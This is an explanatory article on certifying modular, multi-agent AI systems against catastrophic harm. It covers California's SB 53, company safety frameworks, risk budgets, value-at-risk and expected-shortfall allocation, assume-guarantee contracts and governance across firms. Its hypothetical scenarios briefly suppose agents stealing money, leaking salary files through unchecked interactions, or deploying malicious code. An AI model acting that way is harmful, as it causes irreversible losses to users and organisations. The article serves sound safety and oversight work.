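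The limit therefore adds up harm within an incident but not across incidents. Suppose 1,000 agents that run on the same model each steal $2 million. If the thefts are unrelated and spread over a year, the total is $2 billion, but no incident comes close to the threshold. If one attacker triggers them all within an hour, they might count as a single incident and exceed the threshold. The wording suits a concern with common shocks because it covers losses that happen together. But a regulator or court would have to decide when a series of linked failures is one incident, just as an aviation analyst has to decide what counts as one failure condition.

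SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't set a maximum probability for a catastrophic incident. Developers must also report their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, so the law covers some deployments of models the public never has access to.

### What company frameworks measure

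The main company frameworks also start with a model's capabilities, although some cover larger units. The table describes versions published in 2025 and 2026.

| Framework | What it assesses | Does it combine risks? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Frontier models and some agentic systems, with separate thresholds for each category of severe harm | It sets no numerical total across categories or deployments |
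| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | A model's capabilities in each risk area, with safety reviews for releases and some internal uses | It sets no numerical total across areas or models |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) | Mainly model capabilities and the safeguards they call for | Regular risk reports discuss the overall level of risk, but as a judgement, not a sum of separate limits |

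OpenAI's framework comes closest to covering a modular system, because it can require an assessment of an agentic system that is substantially more capable than earlier ones. That would help if OpenAI built the system itself. If another company connected agents from three developers, each developer could assess its own model without any of them assessing the combination.

Using a dangerous model in more places, or assigning its failures to different components, can bring it below a limit on probability but not below a capability threshold. Capability thresholds can still miss a dangerous capability that two models have only in combination.

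In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that something is safe. It reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use and then to release, so the same model can face a new review when its use changes. These reviews can consider who has access and which safeguards are in place, but they still start from one model, while much of the risk in a modular system depends on what that model is connected to.

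## How could a modular AI system be certified?

A certifier could set one limit on the harm from the whole system, reserve part of it for shared causes and interactions, and divide the rest among the components. It would then test everything together. The components' share of the limit holds no matter how their failures coincide. The reserve is the weak point, because nobody can yet measure how often shared causes and interactions lead to disaster, so a certificate would depend on stated guesses. It would also be hard to issue unless one organisation controlled every component.

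### A procedure for 20 components

Suppose an insurance company wants to certify a system of 20 components that read claims, check them and pay customers. It could proceed in six steps:

1. Define the harm for the whole system, for example a loss of more than $10 million in a year that the company can't recover. This counts even if no component broke its own rules.
2. Set a limit on the probability of that harm, here 1 in 10,000 a year.
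3. Reserve part of the limit, here half, for shared causes and interactions.
4. Divide the rest among the components.
5. Test the whole system end to end, including with deliberate faults.
6. Reassess whenever a shared model, tool or credential changes.

| Part of the limit | Probability per year |
|---|---|
| Whole system | 100 in a million |
| Reserve for shared causes and interactions | 50 in a million |
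| All 20 components together | 50 in a million |
| Each component | 2.5 in a million |

Each component needs a share of the allowed loss as well as a share of the allowed probability. The company can allow each one $500,000 in losses and require that the probability of exceeding this amount be at most 2.5 in a million a year. The components' own losses can then add up to more than $10 million only if at least one exceeds its $500,000. By the union bound, the probability of that is at most 50 in a million a year, even if the failures are correlated.

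The reserve covers what the component tests leave out. This includes harm that no component causes alone, such as the salary leak, and shared causes absent from the tests, such as next month's faulty update. *CENTRY* likewise requires its interaction term to fit within the system's budget.

### How the steps hold up

The first two steps are choices that the company cannot settle by calculation. A yearly limit also makes the limit per task stricter as the system does more work. If a component handles a million claims a year, a limit of 2.5 in a million per year means 2.5 in a trillion per claim. Showing this by testing alone would take 1.2 million simulated years without a failure. A hard cap is more promising. If ordinary code stops a component from paying out more than $500,000 a year, the certifier can examine that code and the ways around it instead of every mistake the language model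 might make.

Reserving half of the limit is only a convention, and a reserve can be far too small. Suppose the supplier updates the shared model four times a year, and 1 in 1,000 updates would cause a catastrophe if it reached every component. The probability of a catastrophe from updates alone would then be about 4,000 in a million a year, which is 80 times the reserve. To bring it down to the reserve, staged releases would have to catch 98.75% of the dangerous updates, and that would still leave none of the reserve for interactions. Making the shared cause less dangerous is more useful than enlarging the reserve, because raising the reserve to 90% of the limit would still require catching 97.75% of the dangerous updates and would cut each component's share to 0.5 in a million.

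Dividing a fixed total among the components prevents developers from passing certification by splitting one of them. If they turn one component into two, the new ones must divide the original's 2.5 in a million and $500,000 between them.

Testers can greatly reduce the amount of end-to-end testing needed by introducing faults on purpose. Suppose engineers believe that the shared model has at most a 1% chance each year of producing badly corrupted output. If the system causes a catastrophe in at most 0.5% of those cases, this fault adds at most 1% × 0.5% = 50 in a million to the annual risk, which equals the reserve. Testers can support the 0.5% figure with 600 runs in which they corrupt the output and no catastrophe follows. Testing the full limit without deliberate faults would take 30,000 simulated years. The shorter test relies on the engineers' 1% estimate, which the 600 runs don't check.

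### Certifying the stages of a cascade

In some systems, the components' shares of the risk add up exactly to the total. In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) study systems that send each question to a cheap model first, then to more expensive ones until a model's confidence is high enough. The system accepts at most one answer per question, so its probability of accepting a wrong answer is the sum of the stages' contributions. If a stage accepts answers to 10 of the system's 100 questions and two are wrong, the stage's error rate is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to that probability.

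The method first fixes each stage's budget and confidence threshold, then checks every stage on data that wasn't used to choose those values. The developer deploys the cascade only if every stage passes, and otherwise uses a fallback prepared in advance.

In the experiments, all three stages passed on three benchmarks with a total error budget of 45%, which is far too loose for a safety limit. If no model is confident enough, the system still delivers the most confident answer, but errors in those answers don't count towards the budget. The guarantee also holds only on average over the data that a developer might have drawn, so a particular cascade that passes can still exceed its budget.

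### Dividing a tail probability along a pipeline

An equal-share test can reject a system that is safe enough. If one of the insurer's components has a 10 in a million probability of exceeding its $500,000 and the other 19 each have a 1 in a million probability, the total is 29 in a million. That is well below the 50 available, but the first component fails the test.

Shabadi and Alur let an algorithm choose the shares. They represent the possible ways to do a task as a graph in which each link is an agent and each path from start to finish is a pipeline. A path's loss is the largest loss of any agent on it, and the algorithm looks for the path with the lowest value-at-risk (VaR). If Rᵢ is the loss of agent i, and the tail probabilities 1−pᵢ add up to 1−p, then

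$$\mathrm{VaR}_p\big(\max(R_1,\dots,R_m)\big)\;\le\;\max_i\,\mathrm{VaR}_{p_i}(R_i).$$

This follows from the union bound. Giving an agent a larger share of the tail probability lowers its VaR, so agents with larger losses should usually get more. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Cut the allowed tail probability into equal slices, for example 10% into 100 slices of 0.1%.
2. Draw a large sample of typical inputs at the start of the graph.
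3. Work through the points of the graph in order, so that every point comes after those that lead to it.
4. At each point, try every agent that leads there and every way of dividing the slices between that agent and the ones before it. Run the agent on the saved outputs of the best earlier path, and find its VaR at the level that its slices allow.
5. Take the larger of this VaR and the earlier path's value. For each number of slices, keep the path with the lowest result and save its outputs.
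6. At the end of the graph, return the path with the lowest value for the full set of slices.

Building a solution from partial solutions in this way is called dynamic programming. It avoids testing every path separately, which could take too long because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Averaging the VaRs for different numbers of slices also gives an estimate of expected shortfall (ES).

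This upper bound holds even if losses aren't independent, but it may be less tight. With independent losses, very fine slices and unlimited samples, a search at level 0.9 returns a value no higher than the best path's VaR at level 0.905. Correlation makes the bound too high. For example, if ten agents always had equal losses, the algorithm would give each a tenth of the 10% tail and report the VaR at level 0.99 instead of 0.9.

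Shabadi and Alur tested the algorithm on four simulated control tasks, with tail probabilities of 5%, 10% and 20%. It chose the same path as an exhaustive search every time, and its estimates were accurate to within a couple of percentage points. In a task where a player carries boxes on limited battery power, it estimated the VaR at level 0.9 as 176 time steps, compared with 175 from the exhaustive search. In another task, the eight agents on the chosen path received very uneven shares of the 10% tail, with one receiving 2.3 percentage points and another none. For the agent with no share, the algorithm used the largest loss in the sample, which doesn't rule out a larger one.

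With artificial losses, the algorithm's estimates were still reasonable when a common factor had a weight of 0.5, but that weight produces a modest correlation of only 0.25 between any two agents' losses.

No experiment used language models. The method's formal guarantee also needs far more data than the experiments had. For the eight-agent task, which used 10,000 samples and 100 slices, the guarantee at 95% confidence allows an error of up to 39 percentage points in the tail probability. Reducing that to 0.01 percentage points would take about 150 billion samples. The actual estimates were much more accurate than the guarantee requires, but a certifier can't rely on that accuracy for failures too rare to appear in the sample.

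The algorithm runs each agent on the outputs of earlier agents, so it can detect losses that bad inputs cause. It would still miss the salary leak, because neither agent has a loss of its own.

### Dividing expected shortfall by contribution

Euler allocation divides the ES of the whole system into the components' contributions. *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models* (2014) writes component i's share as

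$$E\big[L_i \mid L>\mathrm{VaR}_p(L)\big],$$

which is its average loss in the system's worst cases when losses vary continuously. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, defines the share for other risk measures as the rate at which the system's risk grows when one component's losses are scaled up.

The table shows 1,000 equally likely runs of a system with two components, A and B.

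| Number of runs | Loss of A | Loss of B | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 985 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At level 0.99, the system's ES is the average total loss in the ten worst runs, which is 90. In those runs A loses an average of 50 and B an average of 40, so these are their shares of the system's ES. Tested separately, A has an ES of 65 and B an ES of 40, which add up to 105. With a limit of 100, a certifier who added the separate values would reject a system that meets the limit.

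Switching off one component at a time doesn't give the right shares. Removing A would reduce the system's ES by 50 and removing B would reduce it by 25, which adds up to only 75. Tasche proves that, for smooth risk measures that are subadditive and positively homogeneous, the sum of such reductions never exceeds the total risk.

A drawback of Euler allocation is that each component's share depends on the others. Suppose B's developers eliminate its losses of 60. The system's ES falls from 90 to 75, but A's share rises from 50 to 65, because the runs in which A loses 30 are now among the ten worst. A could exceed its budget even though nobody has changed A. Tasche mentions the criticism that Euler allocation doesn't fit the decentralised risk management of large financial institutions. Euler allocation would suit a company that controls every component and can recalculate the shares. A supplier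 that sells one component to many customers can promise only that component's separate ES.

Components that reduce harm also complicate the risk budget. According to *Capital allocation under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book* (2018), Euler shares under expected shortfall can be negative when parts of a portfolio hedge each other. An agent that recovers stolen money might likewise get a negative share, which would leave more of the budget for the other components. If that agent stopped working, the other components would be over budget.

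### Does adding up separate risks charge too much?

Adding up separate ES values can greatly overstate the combined tail risk of components that fail independently. For the earlier swarm of 1,000 agents, the sum is 1,000, while the ES of the whole swarm is about 3.

The objection is weak when the limit is on the probability that at least one component fails. If each of the insurer's 20 components failed independently with a probability of 2.5 in a million, the probability of at least one failure would be 49.999 in a million, while adding the 20 probabilities gives 50 in a million.

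For expected shortfall (ES), Nagaraj and Lee recommend charging the common shock in full and allowing diversification credit only on the agents' own faults. If a common shock causes 10% of each agent's failures in the swarm, the charge is 103 instead of 1,000. This discount requires evidence about the shock, because an operator who wrongly believed it caused only 1% of failures would set the charge at 13.

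### A register and a second estimate

A certifier needs to know what the components share before it can reserve anything for shared causes. Nagaraj and Lee propose a register that records which model, prompts, tools and credentials each agent uses. The register also includes ratings of how long the agent works without a human check, whether people can undo its actions, and how much it can reach. Under their proposal, a new version of a shared model requires reassessing the whole system. If 14 of the insurer's 20 components used the same model, for example, an update to that model would require new tests of all 14 and of the whole system, even if the supplier called the change minor.

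Nagaraj and Lee also propose estimating the risk in two ways. The component-based estimate compares the harm each agent could do with the harm its controls could stop or undo in time. In one of their examples, potential harm is 0.3 in normal conditions, and the controls can stop or undo up to 1.5. Under stress, potential harm rises to 2.2 and the controls' capacity falls to 0.6, so a margin of 1.2 becomes a shortfall of 1.6. The calculation applies only to reversible harm and treats each type of harm separately.

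The system-level estimate uses a statistical model to predict the swarm's tail risk from a few things an operator can observe, such as the frequency of attacks, the share of agents running on one model, and the time since the last validation. Bank supervisors use similar models to check more detailed stress tests.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that the two estimates always match only if the observed factors fully determine the component-based estimate. In a simulation where those factors determined it except for a little noise, the system-level model explained 95% of the variation. When Nagaraj and Lee added a hidden factor, the figure fell to 53%. They advise operators to investigate a gap between the estimates instead of adjusting the numbers until they match.

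Agreement between the component-based and system-level estimates is weaker evidence than a gap between them. The theorem treats the component-based estimate as the true risk, but engineers can leave the same thing out of both estimates. If nobody knew that the agents could all write to one log file, for example, the two estimates might agree and both be wrong. Operators would also need records of past incidents to fit the system-level model, and very few exist for swarm-wide failures.

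Nagaraj and Lee accept that many of the inputs to such calculations are guesses, so a figure such as 2.5 in a million can look much more precise than it is. Guesses are still useful if the certificate states them as conditions that someone can check. Staged release has to catch 98.75% of dangerous updates if 1 in 1,000 updates is dangerous, and 99.875% if 1 in 100 is. A company that can't show its release process meets the required rate shouldn't get the certificate.

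### Can anything replace prevention?

Nagaraj and Lee claim that only prevention works against irreversible harm, and that neither detection nor the ability to reverse actions can take its place. Suppose a catastrophe costs at least θ and has probability q in the worst scenario considered. Without prevention, the ES in that scenario satisfies

$$\mathrm{ES}_p \;\ge\; \theta\,\min\!\Big\{1,\frac{q}{1-p}\Big\}.$$

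In their illustration, θ is $50,000, q is about 0.59% and the level is 0.99, so the ES is at least about $29,700. No amount of review could bring it down to the $2,500 limit.

The result assumes that review can't stop the irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks a share r of such actions in time, the bound is multiplied by 1−r. Blocking 92% would bring the bound down to the limit. But the simulated ES is higher than the bound, at about $148,000, because most catastrophes cost more than the minimum. Review would therefore have to block about 98% of these actions to bring the ES down to the limit, which is demanding but not impossible.

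The claim also depends on what counts as prevention. In the paper's medical triage example, a rule that a person must sign off before a high-risk decision takes effect counts as prevention, though many people would call it review. The defensible part of the claim is that any control against irreversible harm has to act before the action is complete.

Removing a permission is still safer than relying on human approval, because a busy person can approve a bad action. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the cheapest acceptable design removes about 99% of the agent's potential for catastrophic action, even though a unit of prevention costs four times as much as a unit of review.

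They turn the claim into a rule for designers. For each kind of irreversible harm, something must stop the agent from completing the harmful action alone, or the design fails. A certifier can apply much of this rule by inspecting permissions, without estimating tiny probabilities.

### Contracts between components

A test result for one component holds only under certain conditions, which an assume-guarantee contract states. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. The agent satisfies the contract if it keeps the guarantee whenever the assumption holds. The paper applies such contracts to the sequence of tools an agent calls, so a program can check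 them while the agent works.

To certify a whole system, someone has to check that every component's assumptions follow from the guarantees of other components or from known facts about the environment. In the salary example, the records agent might guarantee that it sends files only to people with permission, assuming that each request correctly states who is asking. If the email agent doesn't guarantee that its requests do this, the records agent can leak a file without breaking its contract. Checking both contracts would reveal the missing guarantee before anyone ran the system.

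Language models can't give absolute guarantees, so their contracts need probabilities. For each contract,

$$P(\text{guarantee fails}) \;\le\; P(\text{assumption fails}) + P(\text{guarantee fails and assumption holds}).$$

A component test measures the last term, which the insurer could limit to 2.5 in a million. If no other component's budget covers the failure of the assumption, the reserve has to cover it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that deploying language-model agents safely requires probabilistic contracts. To write these contracts, engineers would at least have to list the interactions they know about, but a contract can't cover a channel that nobody has noticed.

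### A budget in dollars

*Delegation Risk*, an online framework for managing AI systems, sets budgets for expected harm in money. It multiplies the probability of each harm by the damage it would cause and adds up the results. In its main example, a research assistant with three components has a budget of $2,000 a month.

| Component | Expected cost per month |
|---|---|
| Summariser | $150 |
| Code deployer | $1,100 |
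| Coordinator | $520 |
| Total | $1,770 |

The table shows that the code deployer uses more than half of the budget. The framework then adds a verifier that catches 99% of malicious code. Its new total is $671, but that total leaves out the $1,000 for code that is buggy but not malicious. If the verifier catches only malicious code, the correct total is $1,671.

The budget also limits only the average loss, not the tail. Malicious code would cost $1 million with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so it adds $100 to the average loss. Buggy code would cost $20,000 with a probability of 5%, so it adds $1,000. At level 0.9999, the expected shortfall is $1 million for malicious code and $20,000 for buggy code. A company that set its priorities by average loss would work on the buggy code first.

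*Compositional Risk Measures*, a companion page, discusses expected shortfall (ES) and Euler allocation as alternatives. It warns that coherent measures need modification if combining AI systems creates risks greater than the sum of the parts. A developer can avoid the need for modification by applying ES to the harm from the whole system, as a systemic risk measure does.

### Components owned by different firms

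Guidance for companies that deploy several agents doesn't yet include a numerical procedure of this kind. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute prepared with support from the Australian government, covers systems that one organisation controls. It recommends testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing the system's exposure to real harm. It also recommends combining several kinds of evidence, such as simulations, operating data and deliberate attacks, because no single method is reliable enough. Each organisation still decides how much risk is acceptable, so the insurer would have to handle the first two steps of the procedure.

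The institute's next report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), covers agents that belong to different organisations. It distinguishes three situations by how much common governance the agents have. The table adds what a certifier could do in each.

| Governance of the agents | What a certifier could do |
|---|---|
| One organisation governs them all | Follow the whole procedure |
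| Several organisations share a platform and its rules | Set a limit for the platform and make a risk budget a condition of entry |
| No central authority governs them | Limit only what each organisation's own agents can do |

The operator of a shared platform could add up the firms' risks without inspecting their agents. It would need each firm's ES, calculated with a common definition of loss. The sum would be an upper bound on the ES of the firms' combined losses, whatever the correlation between them, though it would overstate the risk if failures were independent. To set a reserve, the operator would also need to know which models and tools the firms share. Firms might understate their risks to gain entry, so someone independent would have to check the figures.

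In open environments, nobody can set the total. Reid and colleagues conclude that controls there increasingly depend on public infrastructure and collective action, and that no existing organisation can deal with some of the risks. A firm can still protect itself with hard caps, which work even if it knows nothing about the other agents. But if 10,000 firms each capped their losses at $1,000 a day and all used the same model, one fault could cost them $10 million in a day, even though nobody had approved that total.
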